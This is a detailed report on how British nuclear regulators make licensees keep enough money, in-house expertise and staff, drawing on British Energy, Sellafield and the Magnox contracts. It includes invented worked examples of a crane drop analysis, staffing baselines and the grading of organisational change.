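The Heysham pipe failure is the strongest sign of earlier underinvestment. The company knew that seawater had corroded the pipework and was replacing it in phases when the pipe failed. Its other stations then had to check the condition of their own cast iron pipes extensively. At Hunterston B this included compiling a complete register and detailed drawings, which suggests that the existing records were inadequate. But phased replacement is normal engineering practice, and the Health and Safety Executive did not attribute the failure to a lack of money.

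The fan fault at Torness helped to cause the financial crisis by stopping production, but it is a poor example of underinvestment because nothing in the account suggests that a shortage of money caused it. In May 2002 one of the large fans that drive gas through the reactor broke up because of an unexpected fatigue crack. In August operators noticed vibration in a fan on the other reactor and shut it down before it could do similar damage. The company later inspected all the fans in service at the station and found no developing defects.

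From 2000 to 2005 the company's nuclear stations never produced more than 81% of their maximum possible output in a year, although 88% to 90% was theoretically achievable. In August 2003 it began a programme to improve equipment, training, skills and project management, and it later planned to spend an extra £70 million to £120 million on this in each of the two years to March 2007. The need for so much spending is indirect evidence that the company had probably spent too little on reliability before. The 1999 audit, which found it behind with plant modifications and short of engineers to work on them, is consistent with this. None of this establishes how much of the neglect, if any, dated from the cash crisis itself.

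### The EDF takeover as a test of change control

In January 2009 the government sold its 36% interest in British Energy to EDF for £4.4 billion, or 774 pence a share. The National Audit Office's *The sale of the Government's interest in British Energy* judged this a good price, 10% above the government's valuation. The report said it was too early to tell whether the sale would achieve its strategic aim of getting new nuclear stations built without public subsidy.

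The sale raised a different problem for the safety regulator, because a change of ultimate owner did not by itself require the licensee to transfer its licence or apply for a new one. EDF bought the shares of a parent company, while the licence belonged to the subsidiary that ran the stations. LC 36 has no equivalent of the American rule on changes of control, and applies only when the licensee's own structure or resources change.

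ONR now warns inspectors that an acquisition may remove nuclear expertise from the board and executive team, leaving directors who do not understand what it takes to maintain several independent layers of protection. It also warns that a merger can leave companies with conflicting standards or unclear responsibilities. ONR accepts that replacing a director is not necessarily an organisational change, but considers it good practice to assess the replacement as one.

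For the EDF takeover, this meant that the licensee needed to show that its new board understood British reactors and that its managers could still make safety decisions without waiting for instructions from France. It also needed to keep its own engineers, because seven of British Energy's eight nuclear stations had advanced gas-cooled reactors, a design found only in Britain, while EDF's experience was with pressurised water reactors, the type used at Sizewell B. EDF could offer money and general nuclear experience, but it could not easily replace a specialist in gas-cooled reactors who left.

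The sale went through and the stations continued to operate, so the NII evidently saw no reason to shut them down. This is only weak evidence that it was satisfied on every point, because a regulator without the power to approve takeovers can let one proceed and deal with its effects later.

### How ONR tests whether a licensee has enough money

Under the financial duty since added to LC 36, ONR expects a licensee to work out how much money it needs to operate safely, make reasonable improvements promptly and keep the staff in its nuclear baseline. The licensee must also have that money, or arrangements for obtaining it, and keep records to show this.

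Inspectors start from indirect signs that a licensee is short of money, such as delayed maintenance. If an inspector cannot resolve the problem and suspects a lack of funds, the matter goes to a superintending inspector and ONR's head of profession for the subject. They discuss it with the licensee and may examine its annual accounts, investment plans, safety cases and plans for the rest of the site's life. Where another body controls the budget, they may also ask for the agreement between that body and the licensee. If they still suspect a breach, ONR can hire outside financial experts to help it decide what enforcement is possible, though it expects to need them only rarely.

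ONR asks the relevant government department for assurances about a company's financial standing when the company applies for a licence or for relicensing, and occasionally at other times. Once it has granted the licence, ONR otherwise watches for indirect signs of the company's financial standing.

British Energy's history shows that an assurance given at licensing can be honest and competent and still be out of date within a few years. Before privatisation in 1996, the Department modelled the company's revenues up to 2035 and concluded that it could meet its nuclear liabilities, but by 2002 the company could not. The model had tested a range of assumptions, but they were based on an electricity market that soon changed, and the Department did not update the model.

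Indirect signs have the opposite weakness because they may appear too late. A company can run out of cash in a few months, while an unfilled post or a postponed repair may take years to cause visible trouble. The signs at British Energy in 1999 were real, but they came from management decisions at a company that could afford a large dividend. In 2002 the best warning was in the internal accounts. ONR would probably get earlier warning if it routinely received a cash forecast from any licensee that depends on a volatile market. After the restructuring, British Energy began sending the Department a rolling 18-month cash forecast.

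### What a regulator can do when the money runs out

One objection to the financial duty is that an order from ONR to spend more on safety will not produce money that the licensee does not have. The usual reply is that ONR can stop the plant from operating, and a company that depends on the plant for its income will then find the money or close.

In 1999 British Energy could have kept more engineers and paid a smaller dividend, and the threat of a shutdown would have given it a strong reason to do so. The threat is much less effective against a company that is almost insolvent, because a shutdown stops its income while most of its costs continue. In November 2002 the Department's advisers estimated that permanently closing any one of the eight stations would cost more than keeping it open, with a net loss from closure of £60 million at Dungeness B and £839 million at Sizewell B. The fuel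 at a closed station would also still need looking after.

A regulator in this position may hesitate to use its strongest power, particularly if shutting the plant would also cause power cuts. The NII did keep plant out of service at Heysham during the government's rescue of the company, but it could insist on safety partly because the taxpayer was covering the lost income. At one stage the Department raised the company's credit limit because of temporary plant closures.

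The power to stop operations is therefore most useful early, while the licensee still has money to redirect. Once that money has gone, somebody else has to pay, and insolvency law matters more than the licence. The National Audit Office recommended in 2006 that the Department consider new legislation to help the NII keep nuclear plant safe if its owner went into administration.

### American reactors under new owners

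British Energy is limited evidence that commercial ownership harms nuclear safety, because it is one company and the publicly owned operators of Dounreay and Sellafield had also cut too far. The United States offers a larger comparison because, from the late 1990s, regulated utilities there sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. British Energy half-owned one of the buyers.

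In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram compared the change in operating performance at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at those that stayed with utilities. This removes the effect of anything that improved all reactors equally, such as better fuel. The sales and the accompanying mergers were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, worth about $2.5 billion a year. Most of the increase came from fewer and shorter shutdowns.

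Shorter shutdowns could mean that the new owners were rushing maintenance. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman used the same kind of comparison to test whether safety deteriorated after the sales. Her measures included fires, events that could start an accident, serious enforcement action by the regulator and workers' radiation doses. She found no deterioration, and an improvement on some measures.

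A plausible reason is that measures that improve safety at a working reactor often also protect profit. An unplanned shutdown is a safety concern and also costs the owner a day's sales or more, so an owner paid at market prices has a strong incentive to prevent it. Torness in 2002 is an extreme example of how much such a shutdown can cost.

The studies are good evidence against the claim that commercial ownership generally makes reactors less safe, but they have limits. The utilities did not choose at random which reactors to sell. If they sold some after a bad period, part of the later improvement might have happened anyway. Many buyers also ran large fleets, which makes it hard to separate the effect of private ownership from that of experience. Severe accidents are too rare to appear in the data, and the measures are a poor guide to the loss of specialists whose absence may not matter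 for years. Average results also do not rule out serious trouble at a company whose income has collapsed, as British Energy's had in 2002.

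## Contractors, parent companies and the expertise a licensee must keep, from 2005

In 2005 the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), a new public body responsible for cleaning up Britain's oldest nuclear sites, adopted a model in which private companies would own its licensees for a limited period, whereas the American companies had bought their reactors outright. A licensee whose owner may leave after a few years, and whose contractors do much of its technical work, needs enough expertise of its own to stay in control of safety.

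### Temporary parent companies

The NDA could legally have held the site licences itself, but the government agreed that the NDA should not have day-to-day control of nuclear operations. Separate companies held the licences and managed the sites under contract. The NDA ran competitions to choose a "parent body organisation", which would own a licensee's shares until its contract ended. The licensee kept the licence when its parent changed.

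The main aim of using parent companies, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress on the Sellafield site* (2015), was to bring in private sector leadership and strengthen the licensees' skills. In November 2008 the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) gave Sellafield Ltd to Nuclear Management Partners, a consortium of the engineering companies URS, AMEC and AREVA. The NDA reimbursed Sellafield Ltd's spending and paid it fees, some of them for performance, which it could pass to the consortium as dividends. Sellafield Ltd remained legally responsible for safety.

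ONR accepts that a parent company may oversee business planning and monitor performance, but sets limits on what it may do:

- The licensee must be able to shut down plant or stop work without asking the parent.
- The parent's control of funding must not prevent the licensee from meeting its safety obligations, including decommissioning.
- The parent's representatives should not dominate the licensee's board.
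- The parent should not divert or dilute the technical skills the licensee needs unless the two have agreed on alternatives and put them in place.

If the parent later wants a significant change to these arrangements, the licensee must put it through its own management of change process. Since October 2017 licensees have also had to give ONR information about any transfer or creation of 5% or more of their shares.

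### Why the model ended

In September 2013 the NDA continued the Sellafield agreement into a second five-year period, but in January 2015 it decided to end the agreement. The estimated cost of cleaning up the site had risen from £25 billion in 2009–10 to nearly £48 billion in 2013–14. By March 2014 Sellafield Ltd had completed 91% of the work scheduled since the 2011 plan, measured by budgeted cost. Its next plan delayed emptying two old waste silos, one by 10 years and the other by 14.

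The NDA attributed most of the cost increase to a better understanding of the site, which is plausible for buildings from the 1940s and 1950s. The government told MPs that Sellafield's complexity and technical uncertainties needed a different management structure (Parallel Parliament, 2015). Sellafield Ltd became a subsidiary of the NDA in April 2016.

These findings were about cost and progress, and do not show that the consortium overruled Sellafield Ltd on safety. But slow progress also affects safety, because it leaves waste for longer in old buildings, some of which are deteriorating.

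In 2014 the NDA awarded the second contract, worth an estimated £6.2 billion, to Cavendish Fluor Partnership, which would own the licensees of 12 sites: ten Magnox power stations and two research sites. Losing bidders challenged the award, and in July 2016 the High Court found the procurement defective, according to DLA Piper's *The Magnox Inquiry publishes its final report* (2021). The NDA settled with the bidders, and in March 2017 it decided to terminate the contract because the work had changed materially from the specification issued in 2012.

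This was a failure by the NDA as a buyer. In 2012 the head of the National Audit Office said that value for money at Sellafield would depend on the NDA's ability to act as an "intelligent client". ONR distinguishes this skill, which is mainly commercial, from being an intelligent customer, which concerns safety. The Magnox case is poor evidence about safety under private parent companies, because a licensee can run its sites safely even when a public body runs a bad competition.

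The *Departmental Review of the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, 2021* (2021), by the government's business department, BEIS, referred to "well-documented problems" with private ownership. It also criticised the government for taking the companies back one at a time without deciding whether it endorsed the new model. The public inquiry into the Magnox contract had recommended reviewing whether the parent company model could ever deliver the clean-up, and whether it could really pass risk to the private sector.

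In 2018 the National Audit Office found that risk reduction at Sellafield had taken "an encouraging turn for the better", as World Nuclear News' *UK audit office sees progress at Sellafield* reported. The new ownership can't explain all of this, because costs and progress had already improved in 2014–15, while the consortium still owned the company.

Public ownership also left open who controls a site. By 2021 the NDA wanted to bring the executives of its main subsidiaries into a single leadership team. BEIS considered this sensible, but told the NDA to respond to any concerns ONR had about the licensees' autonomy. ONR holds that the licensee must decide how to manage safety, whoever owns its shares.

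### The expertise that must stay

A licensee can make those decisions only if it has people who understand the site. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this core safety capability as the knowledge, experience and resources a licensee must keep within its own organisation to control and oversee nuclear safety at all times. It includes managers and operators as well as engineers. Together they must understand the safety case, keep it up to date and run the site in accordance with it. ONR expects the licensee's board to challenge any proposal to outsource important safety work or significantly reduce this group.

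The core safety capability includes the design authority, the function that looks after the plant's design throughout its life. Its staff need to know why the plant is designed as it is. In ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025), the minimum knowledge includes the research behind the design, the loads the plant must withstand, the calculations that show it can do so, and the assumptions behind them. The design authority also needs to know what later operating experience implies for the design.

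It must have the power to use that knowledge. It can reject a proposed design change, refuse a "concession" (permission to accept a part that departs from its specification), or recommend that operations stop. ONR expects it to be independent of the operations department, with its head reporting to the board directly or through an executive director. The operations department normally owns the safety case because its staff are directly responsible for running the plant safely.

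Few licensees could employ an expert on every component. The design authority may therefore assign responsibility for detailed knowledge of some systems to a "Responsible Designer", often the company that designed them. The contract must require that company to maintain its expertise and allow the licensee to check it. The licensee remains responsible for the whole design. Submarine reactors and nuclear warheads are an exception, because their design authority is separate from the licensee.

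The core safety capability also includes the intelligent customer function, which lets the licensee buy work without losing control of it. The licensee must be able to recognise when work is needed, specify it, set standards, supervise it, and review and accept the result. ONR's 2025 guide to the nuclear baseline adds that the licensee must "own the outputs". Staff need these skills in departments including training, procurement and information technology. ONR regards the board as the ultimate intelligent customer and considers it good practice to train directors for the role.

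ONR's standard is less demanding in one respect than the NII's 1999 test of whether British Energy's staff could do a contractor's work themselves. ONR now accepts that a licensee's staff may lack the depth of knowledge to do a detailed analysis, provided they can challenge the contractor's work, understand its limitations and lead the presentation of the safety case. The newer standard is more realistic for rare specialisms but harder to test, because a manager may be able to present an analysis fluently without knowing where it is weak.

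### One safety analysis from start to finish

In an invented, simplified example, a licensee stores two-tonne packages of radioactive waste in a concrete building and wants to bring in five-tonne packages. An overhead crane lifts the packages above a floor that has safety equipment beneath it. The licensee plans to hire a contractor to analyse what would happen if the crane dropped one.

First, somebody has to recognise that the analysis is needed. An engineer who knows the safety case would remember that it covers only a dropped two-tonne package. A hollowed-out licensee, which has let most of its own experts go, might order the new containers without hiring a contractor who could correct the mistake.

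Next, the licensee specifies the work. It needs to know how high the crane can safely lift a five-tonne package above the floor. Its engineers know that the floor is thinner where workers once cut a cable trench, so they give the contractor the up-to-date drawings and ask for a separate limit above the trench. A hollowed-out licensee lets the contractor write the specification and sends it the original drawings, which do not show the trench.

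The licensee then has to choose a contractor whose analysts are as well qualified as its own staff would have to be, and check any subcontractors. It also supervises the work. Suppose the analysts assume the package would land flat. A licensee engineer who has watched the crane in use knows that packages can tilt, and asks them to analyse a landing on one corner, which concentrates the force. If the licensee has nobody who knows this, the assumption stays in the analysis.

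The contractor reports a limit of two metres above most of the floor and one metre above the trench. Before accepting this, the licensee's engineer checks the data and method, makes a rough calculation and asks how much the answer would change if the concrete were weaker than assumed. At the licensee that has lost its expertise, a reviewer can check only that the report is complete and on time. That report gives a limit of two metres everywhere, including above the trench, even though its calculations may contain no errors.

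Finally, the licensee has to take responsibility for the result. It writes the limits into its operating rules, trains the crane drivers and explains the case to ONR. When a manager asks five years later to lift packages over a new 1.5-metre-high barrier beside the trench, the licensee's engineers can see at once that the route needs reassessing. If the contractor alone understood the limits, the licensee would have to buy that understanding back, as UKAEA had to at Dounreay.

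ONR allows licensees to have a second contractor check the first one's work. But if the two disagreed, somebody at the licensee would still have to decide which was right.

### Who counts as part of the licensee

ONR considers direct employment the most secure source of core safety capability, but does not insist on it. People with other employers can count under certain conditions:

| Person or company | Counts towards core safety capability? | Main conditions |
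|---|---|---|
| Direct employee | Yes | Is competent for the role |
| Secondee from the parent company | Yes | The parent cannot take people back, singly or as a group, without arrangements to maintain the capability |
| Embedded contractor | Yes, if selected for this | Goes through the licensee's induction and competence checks, and is trained in and works to its procedures and culture |
| Other contractor | No | Is competent for the job and works under the licensee's oversight as intelligent customer |
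| Responsible Designer | No | Has a contractual duty to maintain its knowledge, and the design authority judges its work |

An embedded contractor needs no more supervision than an employee and may act as an intelligent customer. The licensee must justify the balance between its own employees and everyone else in the core group, and show that it will always have access to enough competent people.

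ONR justifies this pragmatic line only briefly, saying that some licensees may prefer not to employ everyone directly. There is also a good safety argument for it. An agency engineer who has worked on a plant for ten years under the licensee's own procedures probably knows more about it than a newly recruited employee, but a rule based only on employment contracts would count only the new employee.

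Embedding a supplier's engineers makes them easier to supervise, but the supplier still employs them and may move them when the contract ends, so they can still leave with what they know. An embedded contractor acting as intelligent customer might also have to judge their own employer's work, a task a prudent licensee would give to somebody else. The NII had similar worries about British Energy's "satellite offices" in 1999.

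### When to buy and when to keep

ONR has no fixed list of tasks that a licensee may not outsource. It expects each licensee to have a "make or buy" policy that considers short- and long-term effects on safety. Commercial considerations may influence the choice but must not outweigh safety. ONR is more doubtful when a licensee wants to contract out the management of an activity, because the licensee may lose control of it. In the crane example, the licensee can reasonably buy the calculation but should itself decide whether to rely on it.

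One argument for outsourcing is that some skills are scarce and a single company may seldom need them. A company building a new reactor has little choice but to rely on the vendor at first, because the vendor knows the design best. ONR expects the licensee to build up its own capability through construction and commissioning and to rely less and less on the vendor.

Licensees also use contractors because their workload fluctuates. Of the 14 major projects at Sellafield that the National Audit Office examined in 2012, three were complete by early 2015, two had been cancelled or absorbed into others, and only three of the remaining nine were still in planning and design. A licensee that hired permanent staff for its busiest year of design work could soon have too little for them to do. Even after the government ended the parent company model, and with it private ownership of the licensee, Sellafield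 Ltd planned to appoint a contractor to strengthen its programme management and commercial skills, according to The Construction Index's *NMP consortium stripped of Sellafield contract*.

The case against outsourcing rests mainly on examples of poor contractor management. ONR says that decisions about contractors contributed directly to construction problems at the nuclear stations at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, and to the explosions at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005 and on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010. These cases show that managing contractors badly can be dangerous, but they cannot show that outsourcing generally increases risk without a comparison with similar sites that used their own staff. The evidence of lost knowledge is more direct at Dounreay and British Energy, because inspectors examined what expertise each organisation had left.

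A licensee can also become too dependent on a supplier whose work is excellent. ONR expects licensees to assess how scarce a contractor's skills are, how much the work depends on knowledge of the particular site, and how quickly they could find a qualified replacement. Licensees also need a plan in case a Responsible Designer becomes insolvent or another company takes it over. Such corporate changes are common. By March 2015, little more than six years after the Sellafield consortium's appointment, URS had become part of AECOM, and AMEC had become AMEC Foster Wheeler. The NDA does not expect to finish clearing Sellafield until 2120, so the licensee should assume it will outlast many of its suppliers.

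## Building a nuclear baseline, from 2010

A licensee needs to know how much expertise it requires before it can tell whether it has kept enough. British Energy had not worked this out before its job cuts. Licensees now do so in the nuclear baseline, which ONR calls a formal expression of the "people safety case".

### A common guide and its revisions

For about ten years after HSE introduced LC 36, the industry had little shared guidance on how to build a baseline. The Organisational Capability Working Group, formed in 2008, began by writing a code of practice on baselines and organisational change. The Safety Directors Forum, a body for senior safety managers in the UK nuclear industry, commissioned the code and published it in October 2010 to encourage companies to share what worked and take a consistent approach.

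The latest issue, the Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change*, is dated March 2025. Its contributors include Sellafield Ltd, EDF, AWE and the enrichment company Urenco.

The 2014 revision drew on three years of use and gave advice on changes to LC 36, which suggests that the regulator had amended the condition by then, possibly to add the duty to provide adequate resources. In 2017 the Forum renamed the code a "good practice guide" because companies did not have to follow it. The guide has more force in practice than its name implies, because ONR helped to develop it, takes part in the working group's meetings, and expects baselines to be consistent with both the guide's methods and ONR's own. A licensee that prefers another method will probably have to show an inspector that it is as good.

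In January 2024 the Forum widened the guide to cover an "organisational baseline", which also included security, environmental protection and conventional safety (protection from ordinary workplace hazards such as falls and fires). Companies could then use one procedure for all these subjects and satisfy several regulators. The Environment Agency already encouraged nuclear operators to include environmental roles in their baselines. The Forum also observed that many of the disasters it cites did not involve nuclear material.

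Eight months later it went back to a nuclear baseline, probably because of the drawbacks listed in the current guide. A wider baseline contains many more roles, takes more staff to maintain and can make it harder to tell what the law requires from what a company has chosen to do. Above all, it can distract managers from nuclear safety. The Forum's example roles for conventional safety include people who assess computer workstations and people who rescue colleagues from heights. A board that has to read through hundreds of such roles may overlook a vacancy for a criticality specialist.

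Companies may still keep a wider baseline, and the guide explains how. ONR accepts this only if they can filter out the other roles and see the state of nuclear safety separately. This is a sensible compromise, although it helps only if somebody regularly checks the filtered list.

### From activities to roles

The licensee first decides who is responsible for the baseline. The Forum recommends that a senior executive be accountable for it, that trained staff maintain it, and that line managers answer for the accuracy of their own departments' entries. The board should check that the organisation it describes is adequate.

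The licensee then lists all its activities that could affect nuclear safety. Some effects are immediate, as when an operator opens the wrong valve. Others are latent. An engineer who puts the wrong lifting limit into a safety case may cause no harm until a crane driver relies on it years later. The list therefore has to include writing safety documents, overseeing contractors and governing the company, as well as hands-on work, and it has to cover work done at head office or at home.

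Next, the licensee separates its core capability from the work it can buy in. If a contractor fills a continuing role in place of an employee, that role goes on the baseline, with a note that a contractor holds it. The baseline excludes a firm that services the cranes and an outside author who helps with an unusual peak in safety case work, but it includes the licensee's own staff who specify and check that work.

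The licensee also draws a chart of its organisational structure, which shows how many people each manager supervises and where the company relies on contractors or its parent. The Forum suggests comparing the structure with a set of design rules, such as how many people should report to one manager. Organisations that have developed over many years may not meet the rules, but the comparison can reveal weaknesses.

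Deciding how far down the structure to go is harder. ONR expects the licensee to continue to the level at which it finds no effect on nuclear safety. If it stopped at supervisors, it would miss control room operators, maintenance workers and people who write safety cases. But almost any job has some link to safety, even if it is as tenuous as the Forum's example of catering. The Forum warns that full scrutiny of every job would divert effort from more important ones. It generally leaves out finance, procurement and general administration, unless a particular person has a nuclear safety role or helps to fulfil a licence condition.

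The Forum groups its example roles by type of work. The following is a selection:

| Type of work | Example roles |
|---|---|
| Undertaking | Control room operator, glovebox worker, maintainer, emergency responder |
| Defining | Owner of a safety process, person who specifies how to meet a standard |
| Directly supporting | Criticality adviser, safety case author, record keeper |
| Supervising | Radiation protection supervisor, team leader, issuer of safe systems of work |
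| Managing, including challenge and oversight | Shift manager, design authority, intelligent customer, independent peer reviewer, director |

The roles vary in seniority. A record keeper is on the list because engineers may one day need to know how thick a floor is, and a human resources director may be on it if their decisions affect the supply of qualified staff.

The licensee then assigns the roles to posts. One post may carry several roles if the postholder has time for them all and the roles do not conflict. ONR's example of a conflict is one person both carrying out an activity and overseeing it. By the same reasoning, the author of a safety case should not be its independent reviewer. NASA had allowed this kind of conflict before the loss of Columbia.

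Some companies record every role separately so that they can see what they would lose by removing a post. This can produce a very long list, and the Forum accepts that grouping roles under posts may be more practical. It still wants companies to record separately any role held by a named expert, because the role belongs to the person and may not appear in the post's description. Emergency roles also have to be easy to find, since they may differ from a person's normal job. A finance manager, for example, may be in charge of communications during an accident.

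Finally, the licensee defines the qualifications, training and experience that each post or role requires. Without this, managers could record a vacancy as filled when the person appointed cannot yet do the work.

### Setting the numbers

An established licensee can use its own experience to decide how many people each post or role requires. For example, it can look at how much overtime a department worked and how far maintenance fell behind at a given staffing level. A new company can start with data from similar sites, but must allow for differences in performance, procedures and regulation. It may also have to estimate the work from first principles.

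The calculation needs a utilisation factor, which is the assumed share of a person's contracted time available for work after leave, training and sickness. The Forum also allows for time spent on line management. ONR expects a company normally to set one general factor for the whole business.

In this invented example, a team that maintains safety cases has 12,000 hours of work a year. It spends 4,200 hours assessing changes to plant, 3,600 keeping existing safety cases up to date, 2,400 on periodic safety reviews, 1,200 specifying and checking contractors' analyses, and 600 advising operators. Each person is contracted for 1,800 hours a year, and the company uses a factor of 0.75.

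Hours available per person = 1,800 × 0.75 = 1,350

Posts required = 12,000 ÷ 1,350 = 8.9, or nine in whole posts

A manager who forgot the utilisation factor would divide 12,000 by 1,800, get 6.7 and conclude that seven people were enough. The team would then be two people short, although its contracted hours appeared to cover the workload.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. With a factor of 0.70, each person supplies 1,260 hours and the team needs ten posts. It also needs ten if everyone spends a tenth of their available time on duties unrelated to nuclear safety, because the Forum and ONR both expect the licensee to deduct that time. Even with the original figures, nine people supply only 150 hours more than the work requires, so one resignation would leave a gap. For scarce skills that take years to learn, the Forum suggests that a company may want more people qualified or in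 training than the workload alone would justify.

The same factor gives the number of people needed to staff one position day and night. A year has 8,760 hours, so the position requires 8,760 ÷ 1,350, or about 6.5 people. Dividing by contracted hours would give only 4.9. A shift crew of seven would need about 45 people, and more if shifts had to overlap for handovers or if the company could not swap people between positions.

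A general factor can be wrong for a particular team. New recruits spend more time in training, and a team leader may spend half the week managing people. ONR therefore expects the licensee to keep checking whether it has enough staff after using the factor to design the organisation.

### Comparing the baseline with the people in post

If the safety case team has only seven people in post, they supply 9,450 hours and leave 2,550 uncovered. That shortfall is more than all the team's work on periodic safety reviews, which managers could postpone without stopping the plant.

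ONR expects the licensee to know about such a gap, justify continuing to work with it, and have a credible plan to close it. The licensee could recruit, move people from other departments, cut or delay some work, or hire contractors. Employees would have to supervise the contractors, so the licensee would need more contractor hours than the number missing. If every ten hours of contractors' work took one extra hour of the team's time, the licensee would have to buy about 2,830 hours to fill the gap.

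As well as comparing hours, the licensee looks for vulnerabilities, which are current or potential weak points in the baseline. The Forum's list includes vacancies, roles with only one qualified holder, undocumented knowledge, long-term sickness, overloaded staff and groups of experts near retirement. It also includes dependence on contractors and on secondees, whose employers may recall several of them at once.

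The entries for the invented team might look like this:

| Post | Required | In post | Vulnerability | Action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team leader | 1 | 1 | Retires in 18 months | Successor in training | Amber |
| Criticality assessor | 2 | 1 | No cover for the one person qualified | None | Red |
| Safety case engineer | 5 | 4 | Vacancy | Recruitment under way | Amber |
| Contract engineer | 1 | 1 | None | None required | Green |

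Red means somebody must act at once because there is no plan. Amber means action is under way, and green means no further action is required.

A vacancy for the criticality assessor matters more than a vacancy for an engineer, although each counts as one. The five engineers do similar work and can cover for one another for a while, but if the only criticality assessor leaves, nobody on the team can judge whether a new way of storing material might start a chain reaction.

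The Forum's own example makes a similar point. The posts in its table require nine people, and 12 are in post, because one policy job has four people in it. Yet the safety manager and the senior engineers are about to retire and another engineer has no successor, with no action in place for any of them. The surplus of three hides the problem if managers look only at the total. (The printed totals are 14 and 15, which do not match the rows.)

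Some licensees review each department's vulnerabilities every quarter and send the results to a senior committee. A manager can train a successor, but only senior executives can lift a company-wide recruitment freeze or raise pay to keep specialists.

The licensee then has to keep the baseline current. If the baseline is in a database linked to the licensee's staffing system, staff can update it whenever somebody changes jobs. Otherwise, ONR expects the licensee to consolidate the changes, generally at least once a year. The licensee should review the baseline every year, even if little has changed, because errors may have gone unnoticed.

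Personnel and planning systems should also identify baseline roles, so that a proposal to alter one prompts an assessment under LC 36. Replacing an employee with a contractor should prompt an assessment as well. Changes to posts outside the baseline can also matter. For example, if the company abolished an administrator's post and each of the seven people on the team took on two hours of filing a week for 40 weeks, the shortfall would grow by 560 hours to 3,110.

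A company building a new power station cannot use one fixed baseline, because the work changes at each stage. ONR accepts a series of baselines and suggests that the company confirm before each new phase that it has the people it will need.

### Why it is neither the shift minimum nor the current headcount

Licensees have disagreed about what a baseline should describe. Some recorded the least activity that would keep the site safe and compliant, while others recorded what they needed for normal or accelerated operations. The Forum now recommends describing a "fully capable organisation", meaning one that can maintain nuclear safety during normal work and reasonably foreseeable events.

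The shift minimum, which covers only peak demand during a fault, is much narrower than the baseline. The safety case team's baseline is nine, but its minimum at 3am might be zero, because the operators already have their procedures and nobody needs a new safety case overnight. The Forum considers operation at minimum staffing unsustainable and acceptable only in adverse circumstances.

The number of people in post is compared with the baseline, and can differ from it on any given day without making the site unsafe. The utilisation factor allows for ordinary leave and short illnesses, but ONR expects a formal risk assessment for absences of more than four weeks.

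If managers labelled the seven people in post as the baseline, the record would not show the shortfall of 2,550 hours. A later proposal to cut the team to six would leave it three posts short, with 3,900 hours of work uncovered, but would look like the loss of one post from an adequate team.

### Can a baseline simply confirm the status quo?

ONR allows a licensee to start from the staffing it needs and compare that with the people in post, or to start from the people in post and explain how it knows they are enough. A well-established organisation may explain this with simple evidence of good operational and safety performance at its current staffing level, but ONR does not accept a statement of current staffing alone. In its April 2026 inspection guide, ONR asks whether the baseline substantiates "the right size and structure of the organisation", rather than assuming that the existing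 structure is adequate.

Good past performance is weak evidence that specialist teams have enough experts. British Energy's stations were running acceptably when the 1999 audit found the company short of them.

ONR therefore asks for indicators that give earlier warning. They should show whether the organisation has enough people with the right skills, and whether those people are achieving what nuclear safety requires. Useful measures include backlogs, excessive hours and the quality of completed work. In the safety case team, overdue periodic reviews would be a sign that seven people were too few, even if the plant had a perfect safety record. But indicators depend on accurate records, and British Energy's staff did not record all their overtime.

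Calculating the number from the workload avoids some of these problems, but it depends on somebody's estimate of the work. Managers have a reason to estimate high if they want a larger team, or low if they have a savings target. If unplanned work brought the team's total to 13,500 hours, it would need ten people instead of nine. British Energy's Scottish licensee made this kind of mistake in the 1990s. The Forum recommends that qualified people independently check the scope of work, role definitions and resources. This is probably the best protection available, provided the checkers know the work well enough to question the estimate.

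A baseline can also become a clerical exercise, in which staff keep the list tidy but managers never consult it. The Forum warns that compliance systems added on to normal business encourage people to care about appearances. It wants managers to use the baseline for recruitment, training and succession planning, and a company's internal reviewers to test whether they do. ONR's inspectors interview directors, managers and other staff, as well as the person who owns the LC 36 procedure, to check whether they understand the baseline for their own area. Interviews are a reasonable test, since a department head who has never used the list will struggle to explain why a post is on it.

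These demands should expose a baseline that has no evidence behind it. They are less effective when the evidence is plausible but mistaken, because ONR has no independent figure for the right size of a safety case team. It has to judge the licensee's reasoning and look for signs that it is wrong.

One such sign is a vulnerability that stays on the record year after year. The Forum points out that this may mean the baseline is wrong. Sometimes it is, for example when a plant has closed and nobody has removed the posts that supported it. But a manager who has failed to fill two vacancies could use the same argument to seek a reduction in the requirement from nine to seven. ONR expects the licensee to update the baseline through its change procedure, so the manager would have to justify the lower number as an organisational change.

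## Justifying a reorganisation step by step, as practised now

A manager who wants a smaller team must put the proposal through the licensee's management of change (MoC) process. Suppose the invented safety case team has now filled all nine of its posts. To save money, the head of department proposes to cut it to six and give the rest of the work to a contractor.

### Screening

Someone must first recognise that a proposal needs assessing. Licensees are supposed to assume that every organisational change could affect nuclear safety, so a manager who thinks a change is harmless has to show why. The Safety Directors Forum makes exceptions for short absences and for replacing one qualified person with another.

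Temporary arrangements count as changes too. Tait and Whitehead cite Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where a gas leak and explosions killed 167 people in 1988. The operator covered absences with temporary promotions and had not properly assessed the risks. The manager in charge that night was not competent to handle the emergency and failed to organise an evacuation. ONR expects a temporary change to have a fixed duration and an exit strategy, which may be a return to the old arrangement or a proposal to make the new one permanent.

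The cut to the safety case team needs assessing, so the licensee enters it in a register of changes and gives it a provisional category. ONR expects the people who do this to be trained in the process and does not accept seniority as proof of competence.

### Grading the change by what could go wrong

ONR illustrates the four categories with examples, some of which appear here:

| Category | Possible harm if managers plan or carry out the change badly | Examples | What it triggers |
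|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major reduction in safety, with possible effects beyond the site | Sale or merger of the licensee; large-scale outsourcing of a function important to nuclear safety | ONR must agree before the change goes ahead |
| 2 | Significant reduction, affecting much or all of the site | Significant cut to a team with a safety role; new shift patterns | The licensee writes to ONR at least 20 working days ahead, and ONR may review the change |
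| 3 | Minor reduction, affecting one plant or department | Small cut to a team; transfer of duties between departments | The licensee registers the change, and ONR samples the register |
| 4 | Negligible or none | Staff leaving when a project ends; cut to a team with little or no safety role | As for Category 3 |

ONR expects few changes to reach Category 1, and wants licensees to choose the higher category in borderline cases.

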